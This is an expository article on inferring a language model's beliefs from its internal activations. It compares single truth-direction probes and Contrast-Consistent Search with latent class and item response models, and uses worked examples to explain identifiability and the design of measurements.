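# Language model beliefs as structured latent variables: beyond a single true-false axis

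## Reading a model's belief from a single truth direction

A large language model predicts what text comes next, and its output is an unreliable guide to the information it holds about the world. It may repeat a common misconception, or continue a run of wrong answers with another. Researchers have therefore tried to read a model's beliefs from the numbers it computes internally. The usual method is to look for one direction in the space of those numbers that separates true statements from false ones.

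Psychologists and test designers have worked on a similar problem for much longer, since they cannot observe attitudes or abilities directly either. They use statistical models to infer these latent (unobserved) variables from the pattern among several things they can observe. Latent class models sort cases into a few unobserved groups, and item response models place them on one or more continuous scales. Whether either type of model could improve on a single truth direction depends on how researchers find that direction and what they assume when they use it.

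### Activations, layers and probes

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gave a model the sentences "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They differ in one word, and only the first is true. The model splits each sentence into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of computations called layers then updates these lists. Each layer updates a token's list using its current numbers and those of the tokens before it. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

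Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations over "The city of" are therefore the same for both sentences, and no activation before the word "Canada" can reflect whether either claim is true. For this reason researchers usually take the activation at the last token, often the full stop. Marks and Tegmark checked this choice by having Llama-2-13B classify the Chicago sentence as true or false while they swapped in activations from the Toronto sentence, one at a time. Only a few positions, including the end of the statement, had much influence on whether the output leaned toward "TRUE" or "FALSE".

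A probe is a small classifier that receives activations and never the text itself. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation minus the training set's average activation, and w is the list of weights. We can picture w as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, called the truth direction, and w · h measures how far h lies along it. If the probe works, the Toronto sentence scores near 1 and the Chicago sentence near 0. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this method to how neuroscientists train classifiers on brain scans to decode what a brain represents, except that researchers can read every artificial neuron exactly.

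### Finding the direction with labels

Given a set of statements marked true or false, a researcher can find w by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. A simpler way is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This difference of class means needs no fitting and little data. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) computes a direction for correctness from fifty labelled examples.

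Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark explain that if activations also vary with a feature unrelated to truth, and that feature's direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference. The tilted direction separates true from false well but no longer points along truth, while the difference of means still does. They tested this by shifting activations along each direction and recording whether the model then labelled false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. In Llama-2-13B, the difference of means over city statements scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. In the larger Llama-2-70B,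 the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. A direction that classifies statements well is therefore not always the one that the model's computation depends on.

The choice of method matters less when the only goal is to sort true statements from false ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the highest accuracy for logistic regression and a similar linear method, reasonable accuracy for the difference of means, and weaker results for a small neural network. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

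These probes might be detecting a sentence's wording or likelihood rather than its truth. Marks and Tegmark have good evidence against the simplest versions of this explanation. Their probes, trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y"), were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models. They also included negated statements, where a likely statement can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later trained a classifier on the wording of city statements and their negations, without any activations. It scored 0.50 on negated vocabulary statements, which is chance, while the published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

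Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and that the true ones among these are also commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe trained on these labels may therefore track one of those properties instead of truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists as a limitation that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

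### Finding the direction without labels

Labels record what people know, which limits their use for finding out what a model believes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method starts from contrast pairs, two inputs that differ in truth value and as little else as possible. The question "Are cats mammals?" becomes the pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The researcher records the activation for each. The most obvious difference between them is the final word, so the next step is to subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and to do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns the two activations into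 two probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training looks for the weights that minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 add up to 1.1, and squaring the excess of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything also makes this term zero, but it is useless. The confidence term adds 0.25 to the loss of such a probe, and is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero. To answer a new question, the researcher averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5. Training does not determine which end of the line is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and kept the better one.

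Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for their bias toward one option, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. The most suggestive result came from UnifiedQA. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

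Later work has found problems with the method. Its outputs are not degrees of belief, meaning measures of how strongly the model holds a statement on a scale from certainly false to certainly true. Levinstein and Herrmann show that training pushes the probe toward extreme outputs however uncertain the underlying model may be. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a contrast pair is perfectly consistent, but its penalty for low confidence is 0.16, and moving to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces that penalty to 0.0001. The confidence term also does more than its inventors intended. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed it and blocked the useless solution by other means. On three sets of simple statements, accuracy dropped from 99% or more to between 59% and 74%. They trace this drop to the loss of the term's pull toward directions along which activations vary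 a lot, which in contrast pairs often include the direction that separates the two members.

The second problem is that features other than truth can also minimize the CCS loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can do this. If p⁺ is 1 when the question has the feature and 0 when it lacks it, and p⁻ is the reverse, both terms of the loss are zero. They also show that this happens in practice. After they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random to film reviews, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar problem with plain statements and their negations. Their CCS probes reached low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate, mostly because they had learned to detect the word "not".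 Researchers still use the method, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds new measures on it.

### What a single axis assumes

With or without labels, the result is one line with "true" at one end and "false" at the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, write down the assumption behind it, which they reject:

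P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ)

P(φ) is the support that the model's stored knowledge gives to a statement φ. The equation P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1 requires the negation ¬φ to have whatever support φ lacks. CCS imposes this equation through its consistency term. A probe trained with labels imposes it by using only two labels, because anything that lowers the score for "true" raises the score for "false" by the same amount.

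A single truth direction also gives every statement a position, because a linear probe outputs a number for any activation, even one from the middle of a sentence that has not yet claimed anything. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that probes of this kind can give scores close to true or false on tokens such as "the" and "of". A score of 0.5 is ambiguous too, since it may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot tell true from false in that region of activation space.

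Finally, the same truth direction must work for all subjects and contexts. Otherwise, a researcher could not trust a probe trained on statements about cities to classify statements about medicine. There is reason to doubt that it does, because Poulis and colleagues find that truth directions change with layer, task and instructions, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) finds them sensitive to context.

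A single truth direction may not capture some beliefs, such as those held to a degree. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, mention the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for which a sensible degree of belief is one half. If a probe was trained only on clear truths and clear falsehoods, we can't assume that the midpoint of its scale represents half-belief.

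A belief can also take more than two values. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made up both names in the statement "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which comes from their dataset. A model may have too little support for either the statement or its negation. The two sides of the equation then do not match, and a single line has no separate place for this "neither" state.

A model's degrees of belief should also be consistent with one another. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author." If a model believes the first part to degree 0.9 and the second to degree 0.8, probability theory requires its degree of belief in the whole to lie between 0.7 and 0.8. A probe scores the two parts and the whole separately, and nothing in its construction makes the scores satisfy this constraint.

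### When an internal state counts as a belief

A direction that separates true statements from false ones might have little to do with the model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for belief, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

The first condition, accuracy, requires the state to be right about matters on which the model ought to be right, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Coherence requires the readings to fit together across negations, combinations and rephrasings. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires the same way of decoding the state to work across subjects, so that a researcher can apply it where nobody knows the answers. The last condition, use, requires the model to draw on the state to produce its output.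 If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward the false end and the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, that is evidence of use.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against this list in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They report high accuracy in large models, reliable changes in behaviour when they shifted activations, and uniform directions when the training data was diverse. Coherence, the condition most relevant to beliefs that interact, was only moderate.

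Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet all four conditions and still be only acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on without believing it. Acceptance shifts with the stakes and belief should not, so they want researchers to observe behaviour across many settings. The objection seems fair, and it is a reason to take more measurements in more contexts.

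An older dispute is whether a program that predicts the next word can have beliefs at all. Levinstein and Herrmann reply to the sceptics that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text, so the goal of predicting text does not rule out beliefs. They also allow that models may turn out to have no state that meets the conditions for belief. Researchers can study measurement without settling this dispute, by asking how many quantities, and of what kind, are needed to describe a state that carries information about truth and influences what the model writes.

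## How latent class and item response models work

A probe gives only one reading of a statement, which is not enough to estimate that reading's error. Researchers use latent class models and item response models to infer a hidden quantity from how several readings of the same thing agree and disagree.

### One hidden cause, several indicators

Suppose a researcher asks a language model three differently worded yes-or-no questions about each of a thousand propositions. Each answer is an indicator, meaning one observed measurement of a latent variable. The answers will tend to go together, so that a proposition with a yes on the first wording usually gets one on the second as well. Both families of models explain this in the same way. The state of the latent variable (here, whether or how strongly the model believes the proposition) affects all three answers, and nothing else connects them.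 Among propositions in the same latent state, the answers are therefore independent and their probabilities multiply:

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | state) = P(y₁ | state) × P(y₂ | state) × P(y₃ | state)

This assumption is called local independence. Leo Goodman illustrates it in the opening chapter of Hagenaars and McCutcheon's *Applied Latent Class Analysis* (2002) with a survey of 1,660 people, in which those whose parents had a lower socioeconomic status tended to have worse mental health. A model that treats parental status and mental health as unrelated fits badly, with a chi-square of 45.99 (chi-square measures the gap between observed and expected counts, and zero means no gap). Goodman then assumed that there are two unobserved kinds of family, "favorably endowed" and not, and that status and mental health are unrelated within each kind. The chi-square fell to 2.74, a far larger drop than the extra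 parameters would produce by chance.

A good fit of this sort does not show what causes what. Endowment might shape both status and mental health, or parental status might shape endowment, which then shapes mental health. Goodman points out that the same data fit both explanations. Similarly, a latent variable that accounts for a language model's answers is only a candidate for a belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions still apply to it.

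Local independence fails when some indicators share an influence that the latent variable doesn't capture. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the examples of several questions about one reading passage and several prompts built from one template. Two such answers may agree because of the passage or the template, and a model that assumes local independence then counts the same evidence twice. Researchers can check whether pairs of indicators remain correlated after controlling for the latent variable.

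### Latent class models

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced latent class models in the 1950s. Each of the unobserved groups is a class c with a size π_c, the share of cases that belong to it, and each indicator j has a probability p_jc of a yes in that class. With y_j equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, the probability of a whole pattern of answers is

P(y) = Σ_c π_c ∏_j p_jc^(y_j) (1 − p_jc)^(1 − y_j)

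The formula multiplies the response probabilities within each class because the model assumes local independence, meaning that responses are independent of one another once the class is known. It sums over the classes because each case's class is unobserved.

Take a made-up example with two classes of propositions. The "believed" class holds 60% of them, and its chances of a yes on the three questions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In the other class, the chances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose a proposition gets the answers yes, yes, no. A believed proposition produces this pattern with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, and multiplying by the class size of 0.6 gives 0.1296. For the other class, the figure is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0144. The pattern therefore turns up in 14.4% of all propositions, and the probability that a proposition with this pattern belongs to the believed class is 0.1296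 / 0.144 = 0.90. The same arithmetic covers all eight patterns:

| Answers | Share of propositions | Probability of "believed" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 31.2% | 0.97 |
| yes, yes, no | 14.4% | 0.90 |
| yes, no, yes | 9.8% | 0.77 |
| no, yes, yes | 7.2% | 0.47 |
| yes, no, no | 6.6% | 0.49 |
| no, yes, no | 7.2% | 0.20 |
| no, no, yes | 9.8% | 0.09 |
| no, no, no | 13.8% | 0.03 |

A value of 0.47 in the last column reflects the researcher's uncertainty about whether the proposition is in the believed class. It is not a degree of belief, because in this model each proposition is either in that class or outside it. More indicators would usually push the value toward 0 or 1.

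In practice the researcher has only the answers and must estimate the class sizes and probabilities from them. The aim is to find the parameters that maximise the likelihood of the data, which is the product of P(y) over all the propositions. The standard method, expectation–maximisation, starts with guessed parameters and uses them to compute each proposition's class probabilities, as in the table. It then recalculates the class sizes and the chances of a yes as averages weighted by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. Tianhua Chen (2025), in *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI*, explains that the class probabilities have an exact formula in latent class models, while item response models need approximations.

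Goodman's second example uses real answers, which Stouffer and Toby published in 1951. They gave 216 people four situations of role conflict, in which each person leaned either toward a rule that applies to everyone ("universalistic") or toward personal ties ("particularistic"). If the four answers were unrelated, about 14 people would have given four universalistic ones, but 42 did. Lazarsfeld and a co-author explained these data with five classes, and Goodman needed only two. In the universalistic class, which holds 28% of people, the chances of a universalistic answer in the four situations are 0.993, 0.940, 0.927 and 0.769. In the other class they are 0.714, 0.330, 0.354 and 0.132. With these values, the formula above predicts 42 people with four universalistic answers, which matches the observed count.

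However, one of Goodman's three-class models fits just as well and gives a quite different account. In it, 17% of people always give the universalistic answer, 5% always give the particularistic one, and the remaining 78% are mixed. Its chi-square is 2.28, against 2.72 for the two-class model, and it has six parameters instead of nine. If these were a language model's answers about propositions, one account would give two belief states and the other three, and the fit alone would not justify preferring the two-state account.

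### Item response models

An item response model replaces the classes with a position on one or more continuous scales. The name comes from testing, where an "item" is a test question, the people taking the test are the cases, and the position, written θ, is a person's ability. The simplest version is due to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

P(yes) = σ(θ − b)

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that turns a linear probe's output into a probability. The number b is the item's difficulty, the position at which a yes and a no are equally likely. The probability of a yes is 73% for a case one unit above the difficulty and 88% for a case two units above it. For beliefs, θ could stand for how strongly a model holds a proposition. "Is it plausible that the bridge will open this year?" would then have a low difficulty, and "Is it certain that the bridge will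 open this year?" would have a high one, because a yes to the second requires a stronger belief.

The Rasch model is also called the one-parameter logistic model, since each item has only its difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

P(yes) = σ(a(θ − b))

If a is 2, a case one unit above the difficulty says yes 88% of the time and a case one unit below it only 12%. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the answer reveals much less about where the case lies. An item with a discrimination of zero is useless, because its answers do not depend on θ at all. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, a review of the field for statisticians, write the same model as σ(d + aθ), where d equals −ab. They also describe a three-parameter model with a floor c under the curve:

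P(yes) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The floor, c, allows for guessing. On a four-option multiple-choice question, someone who knows nothing will still answer correctly about a quarter of the time, so c should be near 0.25.

The likelihood has the same form as before, with an integral over positions in place of the sum over classes:

P(y) = ∫ f(θ) ∏_j P_j(θ)^(y_j) (1 − P_j(θ))^(1 − y_j) dθ

P_j(θ) is the chance of a yes on item j, and f is the distribution of positions among the cases, which researchers usually assume is bell-shaped. Rasch instead treated each θ as a separate unknown to estimate. Chen and colleagues report that the two approaches converge as the numbers of cases and items both grow large, but they consider the version with f a firmer basis for statistical inference.

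Latent class and item response models are closely related. If θ can take only two values, the two-parameter model becomes the two-class model, which is why Chen and colleagues treat latent class models as item response models with a categorical latent variable. Rupp and Templin (2008), in *Unique Characteristics of Diagnostic Classification Models*, add that a model with enough classes can approximate a continuous scale and in some cases is statistically equivalent to one. In practice, researchers will prefer classes for sorting propositions into groups and a scale for scoring them.

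### When the number of yes answers is enough

Under the Rasch model, the number of yes answers contains everything that the answers can reveal about θ, and it makes no difference which questions got them. Statisticians say that the sum score is sufficient. The proof is short. The Rasch probability of a yes can be written as exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)), and that of a no as 1 / (1 + exp(θ − b)). Local independence allows multiplying them across items, which gives

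P(y | θ) = exp(θS − Σ_j y_j b_j) / ∏_j (1 + exp(θ − b_j))

where S is the number of yes answers. The denominator is the same for every pattern. In the numerator, θ appears only next to S. When two patterns have the same number of yes answers, dividing one probability by the other therefore cancels θ completely.

For example, when three items have difficulties −1, 0 and 1 and exactly two get a yes, the no is to the hardest item in 67% of cases, the middle one in 24% and the easiest in 9%. These percentages are the same for weakly and strongly held propositions, so knowing which item got the no doesn't help estimate how strongly a proposition is held.

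Stanford AIMS Lab proves that, among models in which the chance of a yes depends only on θ − b and rises with it, the sum score is sufficient only for the logistic curve. Under the two-parameter model, the researcher must weight each yes by its item's discrimination, so a yes to an item with a = 2 counts twice as much as a yes to one with a = 1. Equal weights can mislead. In the latent class example, three patterns contain two yes answers, but the probability of belief is 0.90, 0.77 and 0.47 respectively, because the first question separates the two classes much better than the third.

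Anyone who asks a language model the same thing in ten ways and reports the share of yes answers assumes, usually without checking, that the ten questions are equally informative. Stanford AIMS Lab describes how S. T. Truong and colleagues checked the items in nine AI benchmarks, whose headline scores are also simple averages. Under the Rasch model, every item should correlate positively with the total score. The team flagged the items that most violated this and related rules, and experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious ones were faulty, with wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording.

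The Rasch model also gives differences in θ a fixed meaning. The log-odds of a yes are θ − b, so the log-odds for two propositions differ by θ₁ − θ₂ on every question. Under the two-parameter model they differ by a(θ₁ − θ₂), which varies in size with the question's discrimination a but keeps the same sign as long as a is positive. Neither scale has a natural zero, so it makes no sense to say that a proposition with θ = 2 is believed twice as strongly as one with θ = 1.

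Stanford AIMS Lab argues that researchers can test these claims more directly on language models than on people. People remember questions, so asking someone the same question repeatedly doesn't measure their chance of answering yes. Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times, with no memory of earlier answers, and sample its answer at random each time. If proposition A gets a higher rate of yes answers than B on one question and a lower rate on another, and both differences exceed sampling error, then no single ranking of the two exists and neither the Rasch model nor the two-parameter model is right.

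### Answers with more than two values

Many useful questions have more than two possible answers. *Module 35 Polytomous IRT Models* (2025), a teaching text from NCME, a professional association for educational measurement, credits Samejima and Bock with the first widely adopted models for such questions.

Fumiko Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, dealt with ordered answers. The idea behind the graded response model is to cut the answer scale at each boundary and treat every cut as a yes-or-no item. With the answers "false", "unsure" and "true", there are two cuts, one between "false" and the rest and one between "true" and the rest. The chance of landing at or above answer x is

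P*_x(θ) = σ(a(θ − b_x))

and the chance of giving exactly answer x is the difference between neighbouring cuts, P*_x − P*_(x+1). For the lowest answer P* is 1, and above the highest it is 0. All cuts within one item share the discrimination a, and each has its own difficulty. With a = 2 and cuts at −1 and 1, a proposition at θ = 0 gets "unsure" 76% of the time and each of the other answers 12% of the time. At θ = 1.5 the chance of "true" is 73%, and that of "false" is below 1%. The middle answer therefore has a peak, while the chances of the two outer answers only rise or only fall.

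Samejima tried a version of the approach, with a slightly different S-curve, on 883 junior high school students near Tokyo. One puzzle used letters to stand for digits, and 202 students solved it, 187 worked out only the first two letters, and 494 did not get that far. The model placed the two cuts at 0.21 and 1.02 and fitted well. It fitted badly for a similar puzzle that students could also start by trial and error. An ordered model needs the answers to be successive degrees of one thing, and Samejima suspected that the students had reached the same partial result by different kinds of reasoning.

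Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored*, dropped the ordering. In this nominal model each answer option k has its own slope a_k and its own constant c_k:

P(k) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ_h exp(a_h θ + c_h)

As θ rises, options with higher slopes become more likely relative to those with lower slopes. The researcher can therefore fit the model first and then read the order of the options from their slopes. If the slope of "can't say" lies between those of "false" and "true", the option behaves like a midpoint. If it equals the slope of "false", the split between "can't say" and "false" does not depend on θ. This would be useful for studying the "neither" state, but one θ still puts all options in a single order, so a "neither" state that lies off the line between false and true needs its own class or a second scale.

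All of these models record an answer but not the reason for it, and people can give the same answer for different reasons. *Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) builds on Bock's formula by giving every answer several hidden terms, one for each way of arriving at it. For example, a correct answer might come from knowledge or from a lucky guess. If one of the correct answer's terms represents guessing, the formula reduces to the three-parameter model. The formula also allows curves that rise, fall and rise again. On data from the 2015 PISA school tests, the model had the strongest overall results when Lee and Jo weighed fit, simplicity and prediction together. However, the answers only partly determine the separate hidden terms.

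### Several scales, and some neighbouring models

One scale may not be enough. In a multidimensional item response model, each case has K positions and each item has K discriminations, which Chen and colleagues combine in a weighted sum:

P(yes) = σ(d + a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_K θ_K)

Suppose θ₁ is a proposition's support in what the language model has learned and θ₂ is how familiar its wording is. An item with d = 0 and both discriminations equal to 1 gives the same 73% chance of a yes to a well-supported but oddly worded claim (θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = −1) and to a neutral claim in familiar words (θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 1). Models of this type are called compensatory because a high value on one scale can make up for a low value on the other. Telling these two claims apart requires other items with different discriminations.

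Latent class and item response models belong to a larger group of models, which Tianhua Chen sorts by whether the latent variable and the indicators are continuous or categorical. Such comparisons are old, and Gibson compared factor analysis with Lazarsfeld's methods in *Three multivariate models*.

| Model | Latent variable | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | one or more continuous scales | continuous |
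| Item response | one or more continuous scales | categories |
| Latent profile | membership in one of several classes | continuous |
| Latent class | membership in one of several classes | categories |
| Diagnostic classification | several categorical traits, usually yes-or-no, whose combinations form the classes | categories |

Factor and latent profile models can use a probe's raw score directly, while latent class and item response models need categories. The two groups are not very different. Chen and colleagues show that cutting the continuous indicators of a factor model at zero, so that only their sign remains, produces an item response model with a slightly different S-curve.

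Rupp and Templin illustrate diagnostic classification models, the least familiar in the table, with a reading test that measures nine skills. The report card for one learner, Margo, gives a probability of mastery for each skill. She has most likely mastered two, is approaching mastery of a third, and has almost certainly not mastered the other six. Nine yes-or-no skills make 2⁹ = 512 possible classes, far too many to estimate freely. The researcher therefore specifies in advance which skills each question requires, using a table of zeros and ones called a Q-matrix.

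A rule then links skills to answers. In the DINA model, which Chen and colleagues describe, someone with all the skills a question requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the probability of a slip. Someone who lacks at least one of them answers correctly only with the guessing probability g. Unlike in the weighted sum above, strength in one skill cannot make up for the lack of another. The same rule would suit a conjunction such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", where a yes should require belief in both parts.

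### What the data can and cannot determine

The parameters of a model are identifiable if unlimited data would determine them uniquely, apart from the naming of classes or axes. A first check is to compare the number of parameters with the number of free values in the data. Two yes-or-no indicators have four possible patterns, whose proportions must add up to one, so the data supply three free values. A two-class model of these indicators has five parameters, one for class size and four for the chance of a yes on each indicator in each class, so it is not identifiable.

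The first two questions of the worked example are not enough to determine the classes. Suppose the classes contain 60% and 40% of propositions, with chances of a yes answer of 0.9 and 0.8 in the first class and 0.2 and 0.3 in the second. Then 45.6% of propositions get two yes answers. Two classes of equal size, with chances of 0.92 and 0.88 in one and 0.32 and 0.32 in the other, give the same percentage, and the percentages for the other three answer patterns are also identical. Even with a billion propositions, a researcher could not tell whether 60% or 50% of them were believed. Adding answer options does not help, because a table of two indicators never has a unique division into two or more classes.

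A third indicator raises the count to seven free numbers for seven parameters, and the two-class model becomes identifiable. No numbers are left over to test the model, so a good fit is no evidence that the classes exist. Four indicators give 15 numbers for nine parameters, so Goodman had six left over to test the two-class model of role conflict.

A latent class model can have fewer parameters than the data have free numbers and still not be identified. Goodman showed this in 1974 for a model with three classes and four yes-or-no indicators. The indicators give 15 free numbers, and the model has 14 parameters: two class sizes and twelve probabilities of a yes. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, explain that these 14 parameters can produce only a 13-dimensional set of distributions, so they can be changed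 gradually without changing any prediction. Goodman's chapter accordingly lists two degrees of freedom for this model where simple counting gives one, and Muthén & Muthén (2010), the developers of the statistics program Mplus, label it "non-identified" in their example file.

Allman and colleagues prove that r classes are identifiable from p yes-or-no indicators if

p ≥ 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two classes need three indicators by this rule, three or four classes need five, and up to eight classes need seven. The proof sorts the indicators into three bundles and treats each bundle as one indicator with many values. A bundle of two yes-or-no indicators has four values, and one indicator alone has two. Each bundle then scores its number of values or the number of classes, whichever is smaller, and a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal requires the three scores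 to add up to at least 2r + 2. For three classes, the target is 8. Five indicators in bundles of two, two and one score 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is just enough, while four indicators reach only 7. For three classes the rule cannot be improved, since Goodman's case shows that four indicators fail.

Offering more answer options reduces the number of questions needed. Three indicators with three options each score 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so a researcher who expects a "neither" class could use three questions that offer "true", "false" and "can't say" instead of five yes-or-no questions.

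These results hold generically, which means for all parameter values except a set that a random draw has zero probability of landing in. For example, they fail when two classes answer every question in the same way, because the data can then determine the classes' combined size but not how it divides between them. Classes that are only similar are identifiable in theory, but telling them apart may take a great many cases. The theorem also assumes that the number of classes is known, and choosing that number is a separate problem.

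Even an identifiable latent class model doesn't determine what each class should be called. Swapping the labels of two classes doesn't change the model's predictions, so a model with three classes always has six equivalent solutions. This is called label switching. Contrast-Consistent Search similarly doesn't determine which end of its line is "true". The researcher has to look at each class's answers and decide which class to call "believed".

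Item response models have more equivalent solutions than latent class models, because their scales have no natural zero or unit. Researchers usually set the average position to 0 and the variance to 1. With two or more scales, they can also rotate all the positions and discriminations by the same angle without changing any weighted sum or predicted answer. Infinitely many such rotations are possible, compared with a handful of solutions in a label-switching problem. A two-dimensional fit may therefore show that two quantities affect the answers without showing which direction in the plane is truth.

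A Q-matrix can prevent this rotation. Chen and colleagues give an example with five questions and two traits, in which the first two questions measure only the first trait, the last two measure only the second, and the middle one measures both. Rotating the axes would make the first two questions depend on the second trait, which the zeros in the matrix rule out. Without such prior knowledge, researchers usually choose the rotation in which each question depends on as few traits as possible. This makes the axes easier to interpret, but it assumes that each question really does depend on only a few traits.

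## Applying the models to activations: what is measured and what responds

Latent class and item response models both start from a table with a row for each case and a column for each indicator. What the latent variable means depends on what the rows and columns represent, although the formulas stay the same. Researchers can fill in this table for language models in several ways, only some of which measure belief.

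### Three designs with the same mathematics

| Design | Rows | Columns | Entries | Latent variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | many language models | test questions | right or wrong | a language model's ability |
| Belief from answers | many propositions, one language model | prompts | the model's answers | how strongly, or in what way, the model holds a proposition |
| Belief from activations | many propositions, one language model | internal readings | probe scores | the internal state behind the readings |

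Psychologists call the entities in the table's rows respondents. In the ability design, the respondents are language models taking a test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits the Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter models to 53 such tables. Eleven come from a mathematics benchmark in eleven languages, and 42 from a general-knowledge benchmark in seven languages and six subject areas.

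An ability score cannot show what a model believes about Toronto, because each model gets one θ for the whole test and the entries only record agreement with an answer key. The design also needs many models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) applies the design to a public ranking of language models and notes that a developer who tracks one model on a custom benchmark has a sample size of one. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) aims to measure dispositions such as suggestibility as well as ability, but a disposition also describes the whole model, not its belief about any one proposition.

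To measure belief, the researcher uses a single language model and makes each proposition a row of the data, so the sample can be as large as the list of propositions. If the columns are prompts, the latent variable describes whatever makes the model's answers about the same proposition correlate. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) fits a latent variable model of this kind to answers from 16 prompts. *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) treats the answers to three to six prompts as votes and infers the correct label for each input from them. Statisticians have long done the same with human raters. The Dawid–Skene model, a special case of the latent class model (*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, 2020), infers a true category from several raters' judgements.

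The activation design keeps the propositions and replaces the answers with readings from inside the network. A small made-up table shows what the data would look like. Each entry is the score that a truth probe gives to one wording of the proposition, from 0 (false) to 1 (true):

| Proposition | Plain statement | Reworded | In French | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
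| Chicago is in Canada | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| The number of stars in the Milky Way is even | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Staakess is in Marbate | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

A real table would need hundreds or thousands of rows. For a latent class or item response model, the researcher would first divide the scores into categories, such as "false" below 0.3, "true" above 0.7 and "unsure" in between. In the first three rows, the negated column mirrors the others, as a single line from false to true requires. The last row breaks this pattern because both the statement and its negation score low. Either a "neither" class or a second dimension could describe this row.

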